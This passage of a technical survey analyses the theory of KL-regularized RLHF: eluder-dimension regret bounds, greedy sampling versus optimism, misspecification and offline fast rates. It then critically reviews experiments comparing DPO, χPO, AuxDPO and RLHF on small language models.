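$$U_t(x,y)=\sup_{r_1,r_2\in\mathcal R}\ \frac{|r_1(x,y)-r_2(x,y)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}\big(r_1(x_i,y_i)-r_2(x_i,y_i)\big)^2}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The eluder dimension adds up the squares of this uncertainty over the least favourable sequence of prompts and responses:

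$$d=\sup_{x_{1:T},\,y_{1:T}}\ \sum_{t=1}^T\min\big(1,\,U_t(x_t,y_t)^2\big).$$

Roughly, the eluder dimension counts how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier data can still mispredict new data. If each of $K$ responses has its own score, a response seen $k$ times has a squared uncertainty of about $1/k$, and the squared uncertainties sum to order $K\log T$. For rewards that are linear in $p$ features, the sum is of order $p\log T$. For less regular classes, the eluder dimension can be far larger than $\log N$. For example, suppose a class has a million rewards, each of which gives 1 to a different response and 0 to all the others. Then $\log N$ is only about 14, but the learner can mispredict nearly every new response, so the eluder dimension is about a million.

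With high probability, the regret of KL-UCB is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\beta}\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The proof applies the squared-error bound to the optimistic reward, so $\Delta=\hat r+b-r^*$. With high probability, the bonus is large enough that $\Delta$ is never negative. Moving from the true reward towards the optimistic one then shifts probability towards responses with large $\Delta$, which raises the expected value of $\Delta^2$. This expectation is therefore greatest at $s=1$, under the policy the learner samples from. (The argument for pessimism with fixed data is symmetric.) The regret is at most $4/\beta$ times the sum of expected squared bonuses, which the eluder dimension controls. Without the KL penalty, the proof has to sum the bonuses rather than their squares, and that sum can be of order $\sqrt{dT}$.

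Because regret grows logarithmically, the average policy over $T$ rounds has a suboptimality of about $1/T$ up to logarithmic factors, which again gives the $1/\varepsilon$ rate. Zhao and colleagues extend KL-UCB to processes with $H$ steps. Their extension adds a factor of $H^2$ to the bound and assumes that the class of value functions is closed under one step of backward planning. If each token of a 100-token response is a step, this factor is 10,000.

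The theorem covers only observed rewards, although according to the paper it should extend readily to comparisons. *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, by Wang and colleagues, gives a version for Bradley–Terry labels with the same dependence on $d$ and $\beta$.

### Greedy sampling without a bonus

Computing the bonus requires searching over pairs of reward functions for every response, which is impractical for a neural network. Wu and colleagues prove that a learner can omit the bonus and still have logarithmic regret. Their algorithm draws one response from the KL-optimal policy for the current reward MLE and another from the reference policy, then refits the reward to all the labels so far.

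Greedy sampling fails in an ordinary bandit because the greedy policy is deterministic and may never again try a response that looked bad early on. A KL penalty prevents this. With rewards between 0 and 1, a KL-optimal policy can raise a response's probability to at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability and lower it to no less than $e^{-1/\beta}$ times. The learner therefore explores without a separate exploration mechanism.

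The theorem of Wu and colleagues still contains the eluder dimension, multiplied by an exponential factor. They print this factor as $e^{1/\beta}$, but Wang and colleagues trace it through the proof and find $\frac1\beta e^{2/\beta}$. For the same algorithm, Wang and colleagues then prove a bound without the eluder dimension:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\Big(\frac1\beta\,e^{2/\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\Big).$$

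Their proof is easiest to follow when the learner observes rewards directly. In round $t$, the suboptimality is at most $1/\beta$ times $S_t$, the mean squared reward error under one of the policies $\pi_s$. The least-squares fit guarantees that the mean squared errors under the $t-1$ earlier policies sum to at most $72\log(2NT^3/\delta)$. Any two KL-optimal policies differ by a factor of at most $e^{2/\beta}$ on every response, so $S_t$ is at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times the error under each earlier policy, and hence at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times their average. This gives

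$$S_t\ \le\ \frac{72\,e^{2/\beta}}{t-1}\,\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta},$$

and summing $1/(t-1)$ over the rounds produces the factor $\log T$.

The class of a million reward functions, each with a single good response, shows how the eluder dimension can drop out. If the reference policy is uniform over a million responses and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the good response a probability of less than three in a million, and a learner that never finds it loses less than a millionth per round. The learner can ignore most of the surprises that the eluder dimension counts, because the KL penalty leaves little to gain from them. But at $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy gives the good response a probability of 99.8%, and a learner that never finds it loses 0.31 per round.

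The exponential factor, which reflects this change, is about 7 at $\beta=1$, 55 at $\beta=0.5$ and $5\times10^8$ at $\beta=0.1$. With a million candidate rewards and $\delta=0.05$, the regret bound for observed rewards, computed with its explicit constants, falls below the trivial bound only after about a million rounds at $\beta=1$ and about $10^{15}$ rounds at $\beta=0.1$.

The worst-case bound also does not show that updating the sampling policy helps. Suppose a learner drew both responses from the reference policy in every round and used the labels only to compute a greedy policy. Every $\pi_s$ makes each response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, so the variance form of the squared-error bound gives a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ this is about 22,000 instead of $5\times10^8$. Greedy sampling may well do better in practice than sampling from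 the reference policy.

### Reconciling greedy sampling with the exponential lower bound

Logarithmic regret seems to conflict with the example of Xie and colleagues, where passive sampling needs a number of comparisons exponential in $1/\beta$ to find a rare, better response. Greedy sampling also gets stuck in this example if it breaks ties between equally likely rewards in favour of the one it started with.

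The two results describe different parts of the same regret curve. The lower bound covers the rounds before the rare response appears, when regret can grow linearly with time. The upper bound multiplies the logarithm by $e^{2/\beta}$, which allows for a much longer linear phase. At $\beta=0.01$, the linear phase in the example lasts about 134,000 rounds, while $e^{2/\beta}$ is about $10^{87}$. The upper bound is logarithmic in $T$ for fixed $\beta$, but it may be uninformative at any $T$ a developer could reach.

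Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The example of Xie and colleagues implies that some such factor is, and a small change to the example strengthens this result. In the modified version, the ordinary response has reward 0, and the rare one has reward 1 and reference probability $e^{-0.9/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, the rare response takes about 8,100 draws to appear, and until then the learner loses about 0.13 per round. The exponent for greedy sampling therefore lies between $0.9/\beta$ and $2/\beta$. For a learner that samples only from the reference policy, it lies between $0.9/\beta$ and $1/\beta$.

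Optimism gives the better bound once this factor outweighs the eluder dimension. Wang and colleagues put the boundary at about $e^{2/\beta}\log T=d$. The table compares the two bounds after a million rounds for a reward with 4,096 features, where $d$ is roughly 22,500. It leaves out constants and the factor $\log(NT/\delta)$, which both bounds share.

| $\beta$ | Greedy sampling, $\frac1\beta e^{2/\beta}\log T$ | Optimism, $d/\beta$ |
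|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 45,000 |
| 0.25 | 160,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.1 | $7\times10^{10}$ | 225,000 |

The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and the bounds cross near $\beta=0.27$. If rewards range up to $B$, the greedy factor becomes $e^{2B/\beta}$ and the crossing point rises in proportion to $B$. At the penalty strengths common in practice, optimism therefore has the smaller bound. But these are only upper bounds, and the greedy one assumes the worst possible reference policy. If the reference policy produces good responses fairly often, greedy sampling will find them quickly at any $\beta$.

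### Tight bounds when every response has its own score

For a single prompt with $K$ responses, each with its own score, the optimal regret is now known almost exactly. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse a variant of KL-UCB with observed rewards and find two regimes:

| Penalty | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta\ge\sqrt{K/T}$ | $\frac K\beta\log^2T$ | $\frac K\beta\log\frac{\beta^2T}{K}$ |
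| $\beta\le\sqrt{K/T}$ | $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ | $\sqrt{KT}\,/\log K$ |

The earlier general theorem for KL-UCB gives a bound with a factor of $K^2$ instead of $K$ in this setting, so for 100 responses the new bound is about 100 times smaller.

The lower bound in the first row required a new kind of hard problem. In the usual construction, one of $K$ responses is better than the rest, but a strong penalty keeps every response close to its reference probability of $1/K$. A mistake about one response then adds only about $\Delta^2/(\beta K)$ to the regret, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. Ji and colleagues instead give each of half the responses a reward of either $\tfrac12+\Delta$ or $\tfrac12-\Delta$, so the learner must estimate all of them and the regret from each mistake adds up. After $t$ rounds, differences of about $\sqrt{K/t}$ are still undetectable. The regret per round is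 then of order $K/(\beta t)$, so the total grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

For fixed $\beta$, the fast rate starts when $T$ reaches about $K/\beta^2$. With 100 responses, that is 10,000 rounds at $\beta=0.1$ and a million at $\beta=0.01$. This threshold matches the size of the first labelling round in *Sharp Analysis*. In both cases, the learner has to know each reward to within about $\beta$ before the curvature of the objective helps.

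### Reward classes that omit the true reward

All of these theorems assume that the reward class contains the true reward. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption and measure the misfit by the largest error that the best available reward makes on any response:

$$\zeta=\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sup_{x,y}\ |r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)|.$$

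An optimistic algorithm has a proven high-probability regret bound with an added term for the misfit, and the bound reduces to the KL-UCB guarantee when $\zeta=0$. Regret is still measured against the optimal policy for the true reward, even though no reward in the class produces that policy.

The squared-error bound can be used to estimate the loss from misspecification. A reward that is wrong by at most $\zeta$ everywhere has an error variance of at most $\zeta^2$, so its KL-optimal policy falls short of the optimum by at most $\zeta^2/(2\beta)$. With $\zeta=0.1$, this bound is 0.005 per round at $\beta=1$ and 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$. Without a KL penalty, the loss could be as high as $2\zeta=0.2$. The loss from misspecification recurs in every round, so regret eventually grows in proportion to $T$ again.

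The condition is strict, however. A reward model that is accurate on all normal text but wrong by 1 on one gibberish string has an error of 1 by this measure, even if no policy produces that string. The algorithm also requires $\zeta$ in advance to set its bonuses, and it learns from observed rewards instead of comparisons.

### Preferences without a reward

Greedy sampling also works when no reward explains people's choices and the goal is the penalised Nash equilibrium. At the equilibrium, the policy has the familiar form

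$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(P(y\succ\pi\mid x)/\beta\big),$$

with the probability of beating the policy itself in place of the reward. Because this probability lies between 0 and 1, the equilibrium policy stays within the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy. Wu and colleagues fit a preference model by maximum likelihood, sample from its equilibrium policy, and prove logarithmic regret. Regret here measures how much value the best-responding opponent could take from the current policy.

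Their proof gives a factor of $\frac1\beta e^{3/\beta}+\frac1{\beta^3}e^{9/\beta}$, which is about 8,100 at $\beta=1$. Wang and colleagues reduce it to $\frac1\beta e^{1/\beta}$, or about 2.7, by directly bounding the divergence between the learned policy and its best opponent. They also give a version without the eluder dimension, where the factor is about 20.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies preference models in which a score that is linear in each response's features determines the win probability. According to Wang and colleagues, it proves polylogarithmic regret for greedy sampling with any strongly convex penalty, but it also assumes that the data cover the feature space, so the bounds are not directly comparable.

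### Fast rates from a fixed dataset

The same reasoning applies to offline learning. Wu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy, with no pessimism, reaches suboptimality $\varepsilon$ under the Bradley–Terry model once the number of comparisons is at least

$$\frac{6\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,C\,\log(N/\delta)}{\beta\,\varepsilon}.$$

With a million candidate rewards, $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=1$, this is about 200,000 comparisons at $\beta=1$ and about $10^{14}$ at $\beta=0.1$.

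They call the requirement single-policy coverage, but the data must cover the reference policy, not the optimal one. $C$ is the largest ratio of a pair's probability under the reference policy to its frequency in the data, and it equals 1 when all pairs come from the reference policy. Covering the reference policy is enough because every candidate policy lies within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of it, which explains the exponential factor.

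Pessimism removes that factor when the data cover the optimal policy, as the offline theorems showed. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* extends fast rates under this kind of coverage to the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies in the penalty. As in the online setting, greedy methods are much easier to run because they don't compute error bars, but they need more data when the penalty is weak.

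### A fast rate towards which target?

A learner can have almost no regret under the penalised objective and still earn much less reward than it could. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35, while always answering C would earn 2. A learner that plays the optimal policy from the start has zero penalised regret but earns 650 fewer units of reward over 1,000 rounds than one that always answers C. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not have optimal ordinary regret, and that the $1/\varepsilon^2$ lower bound still applies when theorists judge KL-penalised algorithms by reward alone.

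Lowering $\beta$ shrinks the gap in reward but loses the fast rate. If the best response has reference probability $p$, the penalised optimum falls short of the highest reward by at most $\beta\log(1/p)$, because always giving that response would incur exactly this penalty. To guarantee a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$, a developer would set $\beta=\varepsilon/\log(1/p)$. Substituting this into $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ gives $\log(1/p)/\varepsilon^2$, which is no better than the slow rate. The factor $e^{2/\beta}$ for greedy sampling would be enormous, since it would grow exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$.

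A strong penalty also makes the task easier because it leaves less room to improve on the reference policy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the squared-error bound implies that the reference policy is at most $1/(8\beta)$ below the optimum. At $\beta=10$ this is 0.0125, so a learner can meet a target of $\varepsilon=0.02$ by returning the reference policy, without collecting any data.

The gap between the two targets matters less when the best response is clearly better than the rest. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and differ by 0.5 in reward, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ picks the worse one 0.7% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.003 below the maximum. But ordinary bandit algorithms also have logarithmic regret when the best option leads by a fixed margin. The $\sqrt T$ rate that the KL theorems improve on applies to the worst case, in which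 the margin shrinks as $T$ grows.

Whether the penalised value is the right target depends on the purpose of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues mention that RLHF often weakens abilities a model acquired earlier, an effect known as the alignment tax. If the penalty represents real losses like these, which the reward does not measure, then a developer wants to maximise the penalised value, and a fast rate towards it is useful. If the penalty only guards against errors in the fitted reward, it does not belong in the target, because the theorems already define the target with the true reward.

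*Logarithmic Regret* argues for the theory's relevance by noting that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 improve substantially with only tens of thousands of samples, which it presents as consistent with the fast rates. But developers usually judge such improvements by benchmark scores or win rates, which do not subtract a KL penalty, so the theorems do not directly explain these improvements.

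## Experiments that test the theorems

Suboptimality is a gap in true reward, so an experiment can measure it only if the experimenter knows the true reward. This is easy to arrange in a simulation with three or four responses. With a language model, researchers can use an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. When the labels come from people, researchers have to use other measures, such as how often a judge prefers the tuned model's summaries, which test the theorems only indirectly.

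### Simulations with a known reward

Zhu and colleagues ran the greedy policy and pessimistic MLE on their own four-response example, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each sample size. The fitted reward converged in the norm that the theorem uses, but the greedy policy did not improve. This is expected, because the single comparison that matters favours the worse response 27% of the time. About 27 of every 100 runs should therefore fail at any sample size, each with a loss of at least 1. The loss of pessimistic MLE shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

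The pessimistic half of the result doesn't quite test the theorem. With the theorem's error bar, the algorithm would still choose the safe response $a_3$ at 500 comparisons and lose 0.1 every time. The loss instead keeps shrinking over this range, which suggests that the simulation used a much narrower error bar, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

In their more informative simulation of rankings, the full-ranking MLE had lower error than the split estimator, even though the finite-sample bounds are better for splitting. This supports the view that the full-ranking bound is loose.

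Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with the optimistic algorithm from *Logarithmic Regret*, which they call K-UCB, on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards. They averaged ten runs of 5,000 rounds at each of ten penalty strengths, from $\beta=2$ down to $\beta=0.0005$. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties. Under weaker penalties, the greedy policy concentrated on responses that were sometimes wrong, and K-UCB had the lower regret.

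The direction of the result matches the theory, but the bounds probably put the crossover in the wrong place. With nine prompt–response pairs, the eluder dimension after 5,000 rounds is at most about 71. Ignoring constants, the two bounds then cross at a $\beta$ of about 0.9 or higher, so they favour greedy sampling in at most two of the ten settings. Greedy sampling's lead extended to moderate penalties, which suggests that the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ was far too pessimistic here. That factor covers the case where the reference policy almost never produces the best response, which is unlikely with three responses unless the simulation is designed that way. The learner also observed rewards directly, so the simulation did not test the version of the theorem for comparisons.

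### A small language model with a stand-in reward

Shi and colleagues tested their four cases of limited reward and policy classes on GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 example answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety and quality of responses. They used an existing model that scores responses for harmlessness as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 prompts and evaluated on 2,000, with three random seeds.

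The RLHF runs did not use PPO. For stability, Shi and colleagues instead drew pairs of responses from the current policy and minimised

$$\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta-\Delta_\theta)^2\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap under the reward model and $\Delta_\theta$ the implicit gap. If we treat the sampling distribution as fixed, the gradient of this loss is proportional to the gradient of the penalised value, so the substitution is sound. The DPO runs also drew fresh pairs from the current policy, and their loss used the exact win probabilities under the true reward instead of sampled labels.

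When the RLHF runs use the true reward, the two methods therefore differ only in the logistic function. RLHF corrects the policy in proportion to $\Delta^*-\Delta_\theta$, and DPO in proportion to $\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$. The experiment isolates the effect of this difference, but it is quite different from the usual comparison of PPO with DPO on a fixed dataset.

In one set of runs, Shi and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 0.4, 1 or 4. RLHF gained a clear advantage as the scale rose, as their theorem on online DPO predicts. The logistic function shrinks DPO's correction relative to a straight line with the same slope at zero. At the start of training, when the implicit gap is zero, the reduction for two responses whose unscaled rewards differ by 1 is about 1% with a factor of 0.4 and more than half with a factor of 4. Each run had at most about 1,900 updates, and in theory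 both methods have the same optimum when the policy class contains it, so the advantage may reflect faster progress and not a better final policy.

Shi and colleagues then limited the models. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last layer and a linear scoring head, using the dataset's safety comparisons. The method that came out ahead was:

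| | True reward | Weak reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Full policy** | RLHF at large reward scales | DPO |
| **Half-frozen policy** | RLHF | DPO |

All four results agree with the theory, but the one in the bottom right cell is weaker evidence for it. Both classes are limited in that cell, and the theory then allows either method to win, so any result would have agreed.

The bottom left cell should show that RLHF copes better than DPO with a limited policy class. However, the logistic function alone can put RLHF ahead even with a full policy, so the comparison to make is whether RLHF's lead at the same reward scale widens when half the layers are frozen. A half-frozen GPT-2-large also still has about 350 million trainable parameters, and it is unclear whether the optimal policy lies outside the class it can represent.

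In the top right cell, the weak reward model had less information as well as less capacity. It learned from a fixed dataset, whereas DPO received exact win probabilities for every new pair, so a full-sized reward model trained on the same fixed dataset might also have performed worse than DPO.

### Fewer comparisons for an explicit reward

Shi and colleagues also tested the claim that an explicit reward needs fewer comparisons than DPO. They trained one copy of the tuned GPT-2-large with DPO and another as a reward model, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. One set of labels recorded which response was better, and the other recorded which was safer. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. As the datasets got smaller, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward for both kinds of label.

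The theorem attributes this advantage to a sparse reward, one that depends on few features. The experiment does not measure sparsity, and its datasets are too small for the theorem's lower bound on DPO's error to apply. GPT-2-large has 1,280 features in its final layer, and with that many the bound applies only above roughly 12 million comparisons, over 1,000 times the largest dataset here.

Ordinary training details could also produce such a gap. Both kinds of model used the same learning rate, which may suit one better than the other. Shi and colleagues say they did not tune these settings extensively. They also trained one of the reward models for six passes instead of three to raise its training accuracy.

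Larger models seem to show the same pattern. According to Shi and colleagues, Razin and colleagues (2026) found that DPO learned the reward less well than an explicit reward model. Those experiments used Gemma-2-2B and several Qwen and Llama models, with general preference data from UltraFeedback and mathematical preference data from RewardMATH.

Shi and colleagues also cite Swamy and colleagues' experiments with Pythia-1.4B, in which online sampling did little to improve DPO. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the policy class was too limited for new samples to help. But the result also fits Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis that a simple reward model narrows the search for a good policy, while online DPO does not narrow it. Many more labels could separate the two explanations, since they would close a gap caused by scarce data but not one caused by a limited policy class.

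### The older comparisons with PPO

In 2024, the main empirical question was whether PPO or DPO produced the better model. Shi and colleagues summarise two of the larger comparisons. Xu and colleagues tested Llama models on safety and programming tasks and found that PPO beat DPO when PPO had a perfect reward signal. Ivison and colleagues (2024) tested Tulu 2 models and found that PPO could beat DPO with a good reward model. Both results fit what the theory predicts when the reward model is strong. However, PPO trains on fresh responses while standard DPO uses a fixed dataset, so these comparisons vary the source of the responses as well as the method.

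The original DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, reported the opposite result. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three passes over the data, hurt its PPO runs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Rafailov and colleagues also ran PPO with the true reward on a task where they knew it, and DPO still achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

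In theory, no policy in the class can beat the one that exactly maximises the true penalised reward, so PPO must have stopped short of the optimum. Most theorems about two-stage RLHF rule this out by assuming that the second stage finds the exact solution.

### What the AuxDPO accuracies measure

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO, their correction for limited policy classes, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. They paired each correct answer with an incorrect one and measured ranking accuracy, which is how often the model scored the correct answer higher. Guessing would give about 50%. They report that AuxDPO improved Llama-3.1-8B's ranking accuracy by 63.3% in relative terms, compared with 57.1% for DPO.

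The published relative improvements for this model and test all match multiples of 1/49, so the base model's ranking accuracy was almost certainly 49%, with every accuracy rounded to a whole number. This implies accuracies of 77% for DPO and 80% for AuxDPO after training on MMLU-Pro questions. After training on UltraFeedback, the reported improvements of 8.2% and 14.3% correspond to accuracies of 53% and 56%. AuxDPO leads by three percentage points in both cases.

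Gopalan and colleagues also scored the answers that the model generated itself, and there the lead was wider:

| Measure on MMLU-Pro | Training data | Base | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy (inferred) | MMLU-Pro | 49% | 77% | 80% |
| Ranking accuracy (inferred) | UltraFeedback | 49% | 53% | 56% |
| Correct generated answers | MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| Correct generated answers | UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |

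Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered scores in some subjects. In biology, the score fell from 55.9% to 52.4% with DPO but rose to 75.1% with AuxDPO. The pattern was similar for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B on RewardBench 2, a set of chosen and rejected responses. Training on UltraFeedback lowered its ranking accuracy from 49% to 45% with DPO and raised it to 58% with AuxDPO. However, IPO, which uses a squared loss, scored slightly higher than AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro when Llama-3.2-1B was trained on UltraFeedback.

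These gains are useful but hard to connect to the theorem. AuxDPO is supposed to approach the policy that two-stage RLHF would find in a limited class, but the experiments compare it with DPO and two other direct methods, not with RLHF. They also measure two kinds of accuracy, neither of which is a penalised value.

Varying the number of trainable parameters comes closer to testing the theory, since the correction should matter most when the policy class is small. Gopalan and colleagues trained between 25% and 100% of each model's layers, and in some runs only the last layer or a few small adapters inside it. Averaged over 20 seeds, AuxDPO was clearly better than DPO in the two smallest configurations, as the theory predicts. But it also often beat DPO when every parameter was trainable, even though a network that size can fit almost any set of labels.

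The exact method could not have produced most of these gains, because it usually reduces to DPO when there are more trainable parameters than responses in the dataset. Even the small adapters for Llama-3.2-1B have about 53,000 parameters, while the MMLU-Pro training set has about 19,200 responses.

The gains therefore probably come from the relaxed version for large models. Ordinary regularisation may explain them. If an auxiliary variable accounts for part of a label, the policy has less to fit and stays closer to the base model. Comparing AuxDPO with DPO runs that stop earlier would help test this.

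### Repeated passes over the same comparisons

The experiments on χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) show what happens as training gets closer to the minimum of the loss. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on the Reddit summarisation task for one, two or four passes through the data. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates over three seeds, with standard errors:

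| β | Passes | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

Extra passes bring the policy closer to a minimiser of the DPO loss without changing the loss, but DPO's win rate fell with every increase in passes. We expect this from the counterexamples with one label per pair, in which some policies that minimise the loss almost never produce the preferred responses.

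With the weaker penalty, DPO had already collapsed after one pass. To fit a reward gap of 1 at $\beta=0.005$, DPO must change the probability ratio of two responses by a factor of $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. The χPO loss can fit the same gap by making the winner about 200 times as likely as before. This agrees with the argument that a KL penalty is too weak to control errors on rare responses.

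After four passes, χPO did better with the weaker penalty than with the stronger one, by about two standard errors. The theory gives no reason to expect this, because the term for overrated responses in χPO's bound grows as $\beta$ falls. Tuning χPO's extra parameters separately in different settings may have caused the difference.

The experiment also does not test χPO's main theoretical advantage, that the data need to cover only one good policy. A direct test would keep the number of comparisons fixed and vary how often good responses appear among them. According to the theorem, χPO's loss would depend on this coverage and not on how badly the data cover other policies.

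### Why DPO can work when its conditions fail

After one pass over the data with a penalty of $\beta=0.05$, DPO did about as well as χPO, although real summarisation data fall far short of the conditions of DPO's consistency theorem because most possible summaries never appear in a comparison. The theorem guarantees a good minimiser, but a single pass ends well before training reaches one. After three more passes, DPO's performance fell by 18 percentage points. Huang and colleagues describe one pass at this penalty as a standard setup for DPO, so practitioners seem to have adopted early stopping without needing the theorem.

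Missing comparisons can also be less harmful than in the counterexamples, because gradient descent starts from the reference policy and may never approach the loss minimisers that are bad policies.

Coverage bounds cannot explain these successes either. The coefficient in χPO's bound is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses, which by Jensen's inequality is at least the exponential of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. In the summarisation experiments of Song and colleagues, that divergence was 69 for DPO and 49 for their hybrid method HyPO, so the coefficients were at least about $10^{30}$ and $10^{21}$. A bound that multiplies the error by a coefficient this large, or by its square root, gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of realistic size. Yet HyPO's summaries beat human-written ones about half the time. The reward model or policy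 presumably generalises across similar responses, which a ratio of probabilities does not capture.

### Assumptions that these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments checks whether people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the simulations with comparisons, and in the GPT-2-large runs that used a stand-in reward, the labels follow it by construction. With human labels, a check would require people to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, so that researchers could test whether the log-odds around each triangle sum to zero. If several annotators judged each pair, the same data would show how much they disagree. A higher win rate or ranking accuracy does not show that the model holds, because a method can do well on either measure even when no single reward explains the labels.

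It is also unknown whether the assumption of exact optimisation holds for language models. A small training loss does not show that a policy is close to the best one in its class, and nobody can enumerate the class to check. Researchers could partly test the assumption by running several optimisers from different starting points and comparing the penalised values they reach under the same stand-in reward. If one run does clearly better, the others have not found the optimum, but agreement between runs would not prove that they had found it.

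The exploration experiments do not measure how many labels exploration saves. The bandit simulation by Wang and colleagues counts rounds of feedback, but its learner receives numerical rewards and chooses among only three responses. The online runs by Shi and colleagues use a language model, but place no limit on queries to the stand-in reward. To measure the saving, an experiment would have to set a target quality and count the comparisons each method needs to reach it. The tasks should include some where the reference policy rarely produces a good answer, because the theorems predict a large saving only there.
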